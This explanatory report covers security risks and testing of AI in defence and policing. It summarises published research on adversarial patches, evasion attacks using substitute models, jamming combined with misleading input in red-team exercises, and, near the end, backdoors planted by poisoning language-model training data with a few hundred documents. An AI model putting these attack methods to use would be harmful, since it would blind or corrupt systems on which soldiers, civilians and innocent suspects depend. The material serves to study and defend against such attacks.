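# Security risks of AI in public security and national defence, and the case for testing it before use

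## What AI do armed forces and police use, and what does testing it mean?

Armed forces and police today mostly use the term artificial intelligence (AI) for software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Soldiers use it to find vehicles in drone video, steer drones and rank possible targets. Police officers use it to identify people from their faces, and intelligence analysts use it to sift more material than they could read. Office staff in all these services use it to draft documents. The harm an error can do depends on the use. A poor summary of a travel policy wastes a clerk's time, but a wrong face match can put an innocent person in a cell, and an attack on the wrong target can kill civilians.

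Much of the public record concerns the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and in November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) changed its name to match. Its programmes carried on as before. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses human intelligence overall, and some experts call the official usage more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

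### Four kinds of deployment

These systems differ in what happens to their output. A recognition system identifies what is in an image, such as a face, a type of vehicle or a target, by returning a label or a list of likely matches. UK police forces use one nationally. *Police use of facial recognition*, a UK government guide, explains that after a crime, an investigator sends a picture from a CCTV camera, a phone or a doorbell to a trained operator, who compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software lists the most similar records, and someone still has to decide whether any of them shows the right person. Police call this retrospective face recognition, to distinguish it from live face recognition, in which cameras in the street compare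 passers-by with a watchlist.

In an autonomous vehicle or weapon, the AI's output goes to a motor or a warhead, and a person may see it only afterwards. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has listed lethal autonomous weapon systems and the analysis of surveillance data among the things the Pentagon spends AI money on. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a testing programme named SABER in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), and has chosen a set of existing autonomous ground and air vehicles as its targets.

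Decision-support systems leave the action to a person but shape what that person sees. The standard example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* describes as an AI-powered intelligence and targeting platform. Errors in this kind of system can be hard to notice, particularly when it leaves a target off the list and the commander has no suggestion to question.

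General-purpose assistants answer questions, summarise documents and write code. An assistant becomes an agent when it can use tools and take several steps, such as searching a database and then filing a form. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its own platform for assistants and agents, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in September that military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had followed.

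These categories overlap. An autonomous drone needs a recognition system to identify what it is flying towards, and a targeting platform is of little use without something that picks out targets. The categories still help testers see where a person could catch an error before it does damage.

The Pentagon is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a radio report on a GAO audit from October 2026. Use of GenAI.mil has grown very quickly, though the official figures need some care. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). That month CDAO (2026) claimed only that 1.6 million people had used the platform at some point in its first six months, a much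 weaker claim that is probably safer to rely on. By late September, a senior official cited more than two million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. UK police and other law enforcement bodies request over 300,000 retrospective face searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Live facial recognition cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024.

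### How a model learns, and how it errs

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. To build a vehicle detector, developers gather aerial photographs, have people draw a box around every vehicle, and feed the photographs through the function. At first the boxes that come out are nonsense. The training program measures how far they lie from the human ones, as a single number known as the loss, and shifts each parameter a tiny amount in whichever direction makes that number smaller. Then it repeats the step, often millions of times. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

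$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is one of the $n$ photographs, $y_i$ is the set of boxes that people drew on it, $f_\theta$ is the model and $\ell$ is the loss on a single picture.

Neither that expression nor the program that carries it out contains a rule for what a tank looks like. Much the same code, with different parameters, could detect tumours in an X-ray. In an ordinary program, an engineer can trace a wrong result to a line of code and correct it. The detector's behaviour depends instead on millions of numbers that no one chose individually, so nobody can find its errors by reading the code. Researchers can recover some of what those numbers encode, but not nearly enough to list the pictures on which the model will fail. To find those failures, somebody has to run the model on pictures and count its errors.

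Training also favours any cue that lowers the loss, even one that a person would think irrelevant. If most of the tanks in the photographs stood on bare earth, the model may have learned to rely on bare earth, in which case it will do worse on tanks parked on grass. Engineers call such a difference between training conditions and conditions of use "distribution shift". Language models such as Gemini are trained in the same basic way, except that they learn from text instead of photographs and predict the next word instead of the box, so they have the same problem. Their errors are harder to count, because a question may have many acceptable answers.

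Errors are simpler to count for a recognition system. A false positive is a wrong detection or match, such as a tractor marked as a tank or a stranger matched to a burglar's picture. A false negative is a miss, such as a tank the system fails to mark. The model produces a score, so someone must choose the score above which the system reports a detection or match. In face recognition this is called the match threshold. Raising it reduces false positives but also loses some correct matches. UK police saw both effects when they raised the threshold on the national database in 2024, Biometric Update reports. With the same model and pictures, a force can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but it cannot eliminate both.

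Error rates are also easy to misread because they depend on the denominator. According to POST, London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts from its live cameras in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true and ten were false. As a share of all faces scanned, the false positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies more than three million scans. As a share of alerts, it was about one in 208, which is the figure an officer needs when deciding whether to stop someone. Neither figure covers false negatives, because the log has no entry for a wanted person who walks past the camera without triggering an alert. Measuring how often this happens requires deliberately sending people who are on the watchlist past the camera.

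### Attack and unprovoked failure

Police arrested 26-year-old Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to CCTV footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He said he had never been to the city. The software had confused him with another person of South Asian heritage, the New Statesman reports. Police are supposed to treat a match like this as the start of an inquiry, but the UK's police inspectorate, HMICFRS, has found that some less experienced investigators do not always understand that they must corroborate it (*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*).

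That account involves no adversary, meaning anyone who gains by making the system fail, whether an enemy state, an armed group, a criminal or an insider. The burglar may well have gained from the mistake, but there is no sign that he or she caused it. A tank crew, by contrast, acts as an adversary when it spreads a patterned sheet over the hull so that a drone's detector misses the tank. The operator's screen looks the same whether the model missed the tank by chance or because somebody hid it.

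Bad light and awkward angles occur at some rate, which a tester can estimate by sampling. An adversary, however, deliberately looks for a condition in which the model fails and then creates it every time. A detector that misses one vehicle in fifty on average may therefore miss every vehicle of an opponent who has worked out what the missed vehicles have in common.

Security here covers all attacks, as well as unprovoked failures that an adversary could provoke or exploit. A detector that does badly on vehicles under trees has an accuracy problem, which becomes a security problem if the enemy learns of it and starts parking under trees. A face search that returns the wrong people when the picture is poor is always a danger to innocent lookalikes. It is also a security weakness if a burglar can pull up a scarf and so send the police after someone else. An assistant that garbles a leave form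 falls outside the subject unless an opponent could exploit the errors. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER at DARPA, sees the main gap in knowledge in how attacks and failures interact. Researchers know of ways to attack AI and know that it has weaknesses of its own, but he thinks they have not fully explored how an adversary could combine these to do real harm on a battlefield.

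### What each test would check

Test and evaluation means planned trials of a system against stated requirements, with the results used to decide whether and how to field it. This excludes demonstrations for senior officers, which set no requirement that the system could fail to meet, and trials whose results arrive too late to affect that decision. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that good testing also helps operators understand what a system does well and badly.

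Suppose an army wants a vehicle detector for a small reconnaissance drone. It writes down that the detector must find nine in ten armoured vehicles by daylight, with no more than two false alarms per hour of flight. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

A laboratory test would probably come first, because it is cheap. Engineers run the detector on several thousand labelled photographs that they kept out of training and count the vehicles it finds. If the photographs contain 2,000 armoured vehicles and the detector finds 1,880, it has missed 6% and is within the limit. The engineers can sort the misses by season, camera angle or type of vehicle, and they can repeat the test overnight when the developers send a new version. But the test involves no flying, so it cannot check the limit on false alarms per hour. It also covers only conditions that someone has already photographed.

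An operational test is a trial with real users in conditions close to actual use. In this test, soldiers fly the drone over a training area where evaluators have parked armoured vehicles among farm machinery and civilian lorries, in places the crew does not know. The camera shakes, rain gets on the lens, and a weak radio link spoils some of the video. The evaluators count both the vehicles the crew reports and the boxes the software draws, and either count can be higher. After an hour of false alarms, a crew may start to ignore correct boxes. It may also accept wrong ones, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

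So far nobody has tried to make the detector fail. A red team does this. It is a group authorised to attack a system as an opponent would, to find its weaknesses. The red team might drape netting over a vehicle, paint a pattern on its roof or set out plywood decoys. It might instead try to tamper with the photographs that will be used to train the next version. An average score is not much use for judging the outcome, because the army wants to know whether any of the tricks worked, what resources it took, and whether the crew noticed.

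"Red team" describes who carries out a test and why, while "laboratory" and "operational" describe where it takes place, so a red team can work in either setting. DARPA argues that the setting matters a great deal. Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. Those results do not necessarily carry over to a real military operation, where an enemy may have far less access. SABER addresses this with a 24-month series of exercises in which red teams repeatedly attack the ground and air vehicles in battlefield settings. When DARPA announced the programme in March 2025, Bastian said that no well-developed capability existed for assessing fielded AI systems in this way.

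Monitoring after fielding means checking how well the system performs in use. For the drone, the army would keep the video, have people check a sample of it for missed vehicles, and compare the crew's reports with what troops later found on the ground. If either kind of error rose when the snow came, or when the enemy brought in a vehicle that was not in the training photographs, the army would have reason to restrict the detector or retrain it. A retrained detector needs fresh tests, since new parameters can bring new errors where the old version did well. A 2021 Pentagon memo on the responsible use of AI stresses "real-time monitoring", KJZZ reports. Monitoring depends on good records, which are not always kept. UK inspectors found that police forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they were using retrospective face searches, according to Biometric Update.

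## Why is AI harder to secure in defence and policing than elsewhere?

AI models learn and fail in the same ways in a bank as in an army. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, accepts that military AI "will likely have the same weaknesses as any other AI system". If AI is harder to secure in defence and policing, the reason must therefore be who attacks it, what the attackers can get hold of, or how much harm an error does. Bank fraud detection and email filtering are better comparisons for testing this than film recommendation, because criminals attack both every day.

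### What a card fraudster is up against

Opponents also study AI models and adapt to them outside war, as in payment fraud. Payment card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to a Nilson Report figure cited in *FraudBench* (2026). Banks and shops try to limit these losses by using models to score how suspicious each payment is, then blocking the most suspicious ones or sending them to an investigator. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Amazon runs. Fraudsters "poke" around for holes in it, and fraudulent orders then tend to cluster just below the score at which Amazon would investigate. When the system relearns from new orders, it therefore gives the most weight to those nearest that score.

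*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes the handicaps fraudsters work under. Every attempt needs a stolen or cloned card, which costs money. An approved payment is weak evidence that the fraud has escaped detection, because an investigator may still block the card later. The bank's fraud-detection model judges each payment against the card's history, and may also use facts that the fraudster can neither see nor change, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular terminal. The bank also keeps retraining the model, so what the fraudster has learned about it goes out of date.

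Lunghi and colleagues point out that these handicaps depend on the attacker's budget. Someone with an unlimited supply of cards could use each one once, finish before the model changed, and escape most of the handicaps. How far, then, would the same handicaps hold back an army, or a burglar trying to avoid the police?

### Bigger budgets and more freedom

Private firms face state opponents too. Groups linked to North Korea stole $2.02 billion in digital assets in 2025, Fortune (2026) reports in an article that draws on CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such groups. Of that, $1.46 billion came from one crypto exchange, Bybit. According to the FBI, the thieves got in through the laptop of a software developer at another company whose platform Bybit relied on.

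That theft did not involve fooling a model, but the same kind of break-in would work against AI. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that attackers who can break into the surrounding computers often find doing so more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, also found that familiar cyber threats frequently outweigh the new ones. State hackers therefore threaten AI in banks as well as in air forces.

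The larger difference is the attacker's motive. A fraudster gives up when an attack costs more than it earns, but an army might spend many times the price of a drone to find a way to blind a whole fleet before an offensive.

Armies also have more control over a model's input than fraudsters do. In one study that Lunghi and colleagues describe, the fraudster could freely change only the time and amount of a payment. An army can choose when and where to appear, and can also alter the scene. The National Academies study stresses that camouflage, concealment and deception can work even when cyber defences hold. But no army controls the weather, and a tank under heavy netting is of little use in an attack. A burglar has less control than an army but more than a fraudster. He can choose the street and the hour and cover his face, but he may not notice a doorbell camera across the road.

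### Captured equipment and secrecy

A small drone that crashes behind enemy lines may have its AI model on board. Unless the manufacturer has protected the model well, enemy engineers can run it on a test bench. Unlike a fraudster, they can try attacks at almost no cost, see each result immediately, and work on a model that never changes. Any attack they find is likely to work on every drone that still carries the same version.

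According to the National Academies study, attacks that need unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems, because those systems have other protections. This seems reasonable for a model on a guarded server, but much less so for one inside a drone that its owners expect to lose. The study also acknowledges that attackers could develop a method on a model they can access and then use it against one they cannot.

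A civilian version of this problem arose when Google published Magika, a model that identifies file types and helps Gmail send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind guessed that Gmail was using the published version and, by working on their own copy, found a way to get malicious files past the live service (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*). They had Gmail's permission and sent the files only to themselves. Google then deployed a stronger version. The attack succeeded far less often against it, even when the researchers allowed larger changes to the file.

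An opponent can obtain a civilian model as well as a military one, whenever a firm publishes it or builds it into a phone app. Military and civilian models differ more in how quickly their owners can respond. Google could replace a model on its own servers, but an army may have to reach hundreds of drones over a radio link that the enemy is jamming. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes a more general mismatch. Defence hardware can stay in service for decades while its software needs changes within days, and every change to a safety-critical system must come with new evidence that the system still meets its requirements.

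Google's publication of Magika made the attack easier, but it also let researchers study the weakness and help to fix it, as the developers had hoped. Banks are less open, and Lunghi and colleagues count confidentiality among the main obstacles to fraud research. Armed forces are more secretive still, with some reason. The National Academies study warns that merely seeing the training and test data could help an adversary to work out how to make a system fail. But secrecy also means that outsiders can seldom check what a state claims for its military AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) attributes this difficulty partly to a history of opaque and misleading claims. The case for secrecy is weaker once an enemy has captured a drone and can examine it, because secrecy then mainly hides its flaws from people who would have reported them.

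### Data for a war that has not happened

Commercial machine learning has made prediction easier, but prediction still needs good data and clear judgement about what to aim for. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that both may be scarcer in war. In an earlier paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, they accepted that machines might replace people where the problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful.

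Fraud is a small share of all payments, but Amazon handles so many orders that its system receives many new examples every day and can soon detect changes in fraudsters' habits. An army at peace may have no examples of the enemy's newest vehicle, or of data from its own sensors under fire. If its model later encounters these, the input will differ from the training data. According to the National Academies study, a model cannot reliably detect this distribution shift, so it may give a confident wrong answer instead of a warning.

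The war in Ukraine has made military data less scarce. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that allies could use the country's battlefield data to train drone AI, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drones, told the think tank CEPA that his country had in effect built "a universal military dataset", with labelled pictures and video of vehicles, drones and infantry.

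"Universal" is probably too strong. CEPA's own example, a system to intercept Shahed attack drones, needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds and gains nothing from pictures of tanks. Pictures of tanks in Ukrainian fields would presumably do little to help find ships in the Pacific.

The source of the data matters as well. Most of a bank's data come from honest customers, and Lunghi and colleagues doubt that even many fraudsters together could usually make enough payments to corrupt them. In wartime footage, the enemy chose where to put every one of its vehicles. An army that retrains its AI on such footage has to allow for this, and for the enemy trying to make the next battle unlike the last. Civilian planners also lack data on rare disasters such as earthquakes, but no one is deliberately making those disasters differ from earlier ones.

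None of this applies with much force to police face recognition, since photographs of faces are plentiful.

### Errors that nobody can refund

Amazon can put a price on each of its mistakes. Let $v$ be the price of an order and $s$ the estimated probability that it is fraudulent. An honest order earns a share $m$ of the price as profit, and a fraudulent one that gets through loses a share $d$. An investigation costs $c$, and annoying an honest customer costs a further $f$. Butler and colleagues show that the shop does best to let the order pass if

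$$s < 1 - \frac{vd - c}{v(m+d) + f}$$

For a $500 pair of shoes with a 10% profit margin, $m$ is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.9. If an investigation costs $5 and an annoyed customer costs $20, the limit is about 14%, so the shop should investigate any such order that looks riskier than that. The shop will sometimes be wrong, but it can make up the loss on later orders, and the system learns from the frauds that got through.

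An army that strikes the wrong house can pay compensation, but it cannot bring anyone back to life, so it cannot responsibly let errors through in order to learn from them. Shaza Arif writes in an essay for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, that manipulated AI could lead forces to fire on their own side or could escalate a conflict that neither government wanted to widen.

Many civilian machines can stop when they meet conditions outside their tested limits, but Sofia and colleagues point out that stopping can itself mean failure on a military mission. An air-defence system that shuts down during a raid, for example, leaves the people below it unprotected. The paper acknowledges that civilian crewed aircraft have the same problem. Fatal errors are not unique to defence either, since medical software and aircraft controls can also kill.

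The $f$ in Amazon's formula has no good equivalent in policing. A shop has a financial reason to notice its false alarms, because customers it keeps annoying take their money elsewhere. A police force loses no revenue when it stops people whom a face recognition system wrongly picked out. Those people cannot move to another force, and they may not even know that they were in the search. Unless someone deliberately counts these errors, they may go unnoticed, along with any weakness that an adversary could exploit to cause more of them. A few civilian bodies, such as tax and welfare offices, also deal with people who cannot leave, but they do not normally make arrests.

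### One flaw in 200 drones

Suppose an army sends out 200 drones, each with a 2% chance of failing on each mission. On average, four drones fail per mission. If the failures are independent, meaning that one drone's failure makes another's no more likely, more than ten fail in only about one mission in 400, and the chance of losing all 200 is $0.02^{200}$, or roughly one in $10^{340}$.

Suppose instead that all 200 drones carry the same model, and that a flaw in it disables every drone in 2% of missions, perhaps when the sun is at a certain angle. The average loss is still $0.02 \times 200 = 4$ drones per mission, but on average one mission in 50 loses the entire fleet and the other 49 lose nothing. Over 50 missions, the chance of losing the entire fleet at least once is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

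A test report that gives only the average failure rate would show 2% for both fleets. To tell them apart, testers have to record which failures happened together and in what conditions. An adversary who discovers the flaw can wait until the sun reaches that angle.

In August 2025 a global outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen of the US Navy's unmanned vessels adrift off California for almost an hour, according to *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). The cause was a communications fault rather than a flaw in AI, but it disabled many vessels at once. Such shared failures also happen outside the military. The same outage affected millions of other Starlink users, and a flaw in a bank's fraud model could expose all of its customers at once. However, the bank can usually halt payments while its engineers look for the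 cause.

Variety is one remedy. Arif recommends independent kinds of sensor, so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system. If half of the 200 drones used a second model with an independent 2% flaw, the average loss would still be four drones, but the army would lose all 200 in only one mission in 2,500 and half of them in about one in 25. Making the flaws independent is hard, because models that learn from similar data often share weaknesses.

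### Where armies and police forces differ

A police force's usual opponent is a criminal with little money and no laboratory, although organised gangs and foreign spies are better equipped. Most of the people whose faces it scans are not opponents. For police, accidental errors may well do more harm than attacks, and a simple accuracy test on realistic pictures would reveal much of the danger. An army that tested only for accuracy would miss the main danger an enemy adds, which is deliberate attack on the system.

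Militaries and police also have different legal duties. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, but it allows some civilian deaths if they are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Sofia and colleagues also read it as requiring meaningful human control over force, meaning an operator must be able to intervene in time. Police have no comparable allowance for harm to bystanders. In the UK, they generally need reasonable grounds to suspect the particular person they arrest, and a court may later examine those grounds.

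Courts and inspectors also make policing more open than defence. London's Metropolitan Police counts its live facial recognition alerts, and the figures are public. The US Navy's trouble with Starlink became public because Reuters obtained internal documents.

When police software is wrong, an innocent person may be arrested, or a victim may see no one charged. Errors in military software harm soldiers, who at least belong to the organisation that chose the system, and civilians, who may live in another country and have no way to complain through a vote or a court.

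Most of the reasons AI is harder to secure in defence and policing are matters of degree. Banks and email providers also face state opponents, attackers who adapt, models that fall into the wrong hands, the need for secrecy and flaws shared across systems, and errors in hospitals can also kill. Two reasons seem closer to unique. Armies have to prepare for events that an enemy will deliberately make unlike their data, and both armies and police use force on people who never agreed to the system and cannot opt out. Civilian security methods are still worth borrowing, but a good record against card fraud is weak evidence that a system will withstand a military attack. Sofia and colleagues, who want to bring more civilian technology into defence, agree that success in civilian use does not make a technology ready for defence.

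## How can an adversary make these systems fail, and has it happened in the field?

An enemy can try to defeat the vehicle detector on a reconnaissance drone by repainting the tank, dazzling the camera, jamming the radio that carries the video, corrupting the photographs used to train the next version, or breaking into the computer that stores the model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for companies interested in DARPA's red-team programme, marks eight such points of attack on a diagram of a typical battlefield system. Bastian complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that research has concentrated too much on one of them, the model itself.

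### Changing what the model sees

An evasion attack changes what a trained model sees so that it gives a wrong answer. Let $x$ be a photograph, written as a long list of pixel values, and let $f(x)$ be the model's answer. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The double bars denote the size of the change, such as the largest change in any one pixel's value, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit the attacker must stay within. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a person sees the same tank in both photographs, but the model detects a tank only in the first.

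Finding $\delta$ uses much the same arithmetic as training, which adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker with a copy of the model keeps the parameters fixed, calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixel values to raise the loss. A photograph can have millions of pixels, so adjustments that are individually too small to see can add up to a large change in the model's output.

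An attacker without a copy of the target model can train a substitute on similar pictures, find a $\delta$ that fools the substitute, and try it on the real target. This works surprisingly often. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, measured how much less successful attackers are when they know less about the target. The researchers trained a small model to sort tiny photographs into ten categories, and it got 73% of them right. They then attacked it using five levels of inside knowledge.

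| What the attacker has | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Blind guessing among ten categories would be right about 10% of the time, so even the attacker who knew nothing had nearly ruined the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that armed forces should keep their parameters and training data secret, but their results only modestly support this advice. Secrecy saved ten percentage points out of 65, and they consider a model at 18% useless enough to disrupt an operation. Secrecy did make the attack harder, because the attacker had to collect and label his own pictures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used a toy model, and they urge the Pentagon to repeat the measurement on models in real use.

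The same table roughly shows how much stealing a model helps someone planning evasion. A thief may capture the hardware, copy the file from a server, or probe the model, which means sending it many inputs and studying the answers until he can build an imitation or reconstruct some of the training data. The data can also be valuable in itself, since the pictures used to train an intelligence agency's model would presumably reveal a good deal about what that agency can photograph.

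The study also tried two defences against theft, and both had drawbacks. The first was to train several models, field one, and keep the others in reserve in case it was stolen. Splitting the data three ways made each model weaker, and the attacker with no inside knowledge reduced its accuracy to between 10% and 12%, instead of 18%. The second was to scramble the pixels in a secret way before passing them to the model. This made the attacks less effective, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20%.

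### From the image file to the battlefield

All of those attacks edited the image file, which an attacker can rarely do with a drone's camera. The attacker has to change the tank itself, and distance, angle, light, rain and motion blur then affect the picture before it reaches the model. If $t$ is one combination of these conditions, the attacker needs a single pattern $\delta$ for which $f(t(x+\delta))$ is wrong under nearly every $t$ that might occur, and the drone's operator or the weather determines $t$.

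Zhang and colleagues tested this with a Jeep Wrangler. They drove it around a remote property of dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches on the Jeep and along its route. They gave the attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of the three detection models. When they added the patches to the images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches were less effective, though at 100 feet they could still cause a model to draw two boxes around parts of the Jeep instead of one around the whole. At greater heights the camera could not resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared.

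Military surveillance often works from much further away than 400 feet. The study estimates that an army would need patches at least the size of football fields, which rules out hiding anything that moves. It also estimates that even a patch with a 99% success rate would leave a vehicle visible once every 3.3 seconds in video. That figure, $1/(30 \times 0.01)$ at 30 frames a second, seems too reassuring because consecutive frames are nearly the same picture. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the detections might cluster, with long gaps in which the vehicle could get away.

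The trial had other weaknesses. It used one vehicle at one site, two of the three models had not been trained on desert scenes, and one of them often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. It also tested only cameras looking down from a height. A small attack drone that flies into its target gets much closer than 100 feet in its last seconds, and a doorbell camera is even closer to a burglar. Angle and light would still make the attack harder in those cases, but distance would do little to protect the model.

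Digital inputs offer no such protection. The Google researchers who got malicious files past Gmail's live scanner had an easier task than the team with the Jeep, because an attachment arrives exactly as the sender wrote it. The same is true of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that a language model processes and the model follows it as an instruction.

### Cheaper ways to hide

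An adversary can also use simpler tricks than a computer-designed patch. One of the RAND experiments involved synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from radar echoes as an aircraft flies past and works at night and through vegetation. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates joined at right angles, bounces radar straight back and shows up as a bright spot. In a simulation, placing a foot-wide reflector on the middle of each vehicle cut a detector's score from 57% to 32%, on a measure that requires both the position and the type of vehicle to be right. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the detector on pictures that included reflectors, it scored 56%. The study considers reflectors a poor way to hide, because a bright spot also draws a human analyst's attention.

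In tests on speech, simple attacks did more damage than a sophisticated one. Zhang and colleagues altered a recording of the words "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward", although a listener could hear no difference. This method requires full knowledge of the model and does not work reliably when the sound has to travel through the air. The researchers then compared it with simpler methods on a model that recognises speakers by their voices, which was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. The sophisticated attack reduced accuracy to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate (the number of times per second that the recording captures the sound) reduced it to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which people could not hear, reduced accuracy significantly.

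This comparison is a little unfair to the sophisticated method, which its inventors designed to fool transcription rather than speaker recognition. A more recent attack called FAKEBOB does work through the air and without inside knowledge, with success rates of 70% to 100%. According to the study, though, researchers typically test such attacks in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Still, the experiments support the study's general conclusion that an enemy who wants to hide something will often find an easier method than attacking the mathematics of the model.

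Using several kinds of sensor makes hiding harder. A printed patch does not affect a radar image, and neither a patch nor a reflector stops an army from intercepting the vehicle's radio. However, the combination has to be well designed. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser ranging killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody had attacked the car, but an enemy who knew of such a flaw could try to make the software keep reclassifying what it detects.

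### Jamming the sensor or the link

Armies jammed and faked radio signals long before AI. The RAND study describes how each side in the Second World War kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar, and how the advantage went to whichever side first noticed that a device had stopped working and replaced it. The same techniques can blind a drone's sensors or cut its video feed, whether or not the drone uses AI.

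AI has nonetheless changed what jamming can achieve. Armies put AI on drones partly so that the drones can finish a mission after jamming has cut off the operator. In one exercise that Bastian planned for SABER, the red team exploits this by first jamming or hijacking the link so that no person is in control, then feeding misleading input to the AI that takes over. The first step removes the operator, who was the person most likely to notice the deception. Testing each step separately could miss the danger, since the drone may cope with a lost link when its camera input is sound, and the operator may notice misleading input when the link is working.

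This is also why SABER counts a break-in or a jammed signal only when it makes the AI itself go wrong. Merely cutting a radio link or crashing a computer falls outside the programme.

### Poison in the training data

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that it learns something false or harmful. The most useful result for an attacker is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A detector with a backdoor might find every tank in an army's tests and then ignore any tank with a particular mark on its turret. Testers would find the fault only if they tried that mark, and they have no reason to know it exists.

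Until recently, researchers usually described the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. This reassured the makers of large language models, because even a small percentage of their enormous training data is an impractical amount of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a percentage is the right measure. Most of the team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science.

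The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. Into this text the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which began as ordinary prose and turned to gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. Each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents was run three times with different random settings, for 72 models in all.

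The researchers tested the backdoor by having each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it rises sharply when a model produces nonsense. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 in every size of model at the end of training, and the models wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

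The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, and they worked about as well on both. An earlier study had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. One person could write 250 documents, but 0.1% of the largest model's data would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length, which would be a substantial operation even for a state.

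Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to publish his where the developer collects text, and they would have to survive any filtering. The paper cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one typical training collection. If that estimate is roughly right, access to the data is not much of an obstacle.

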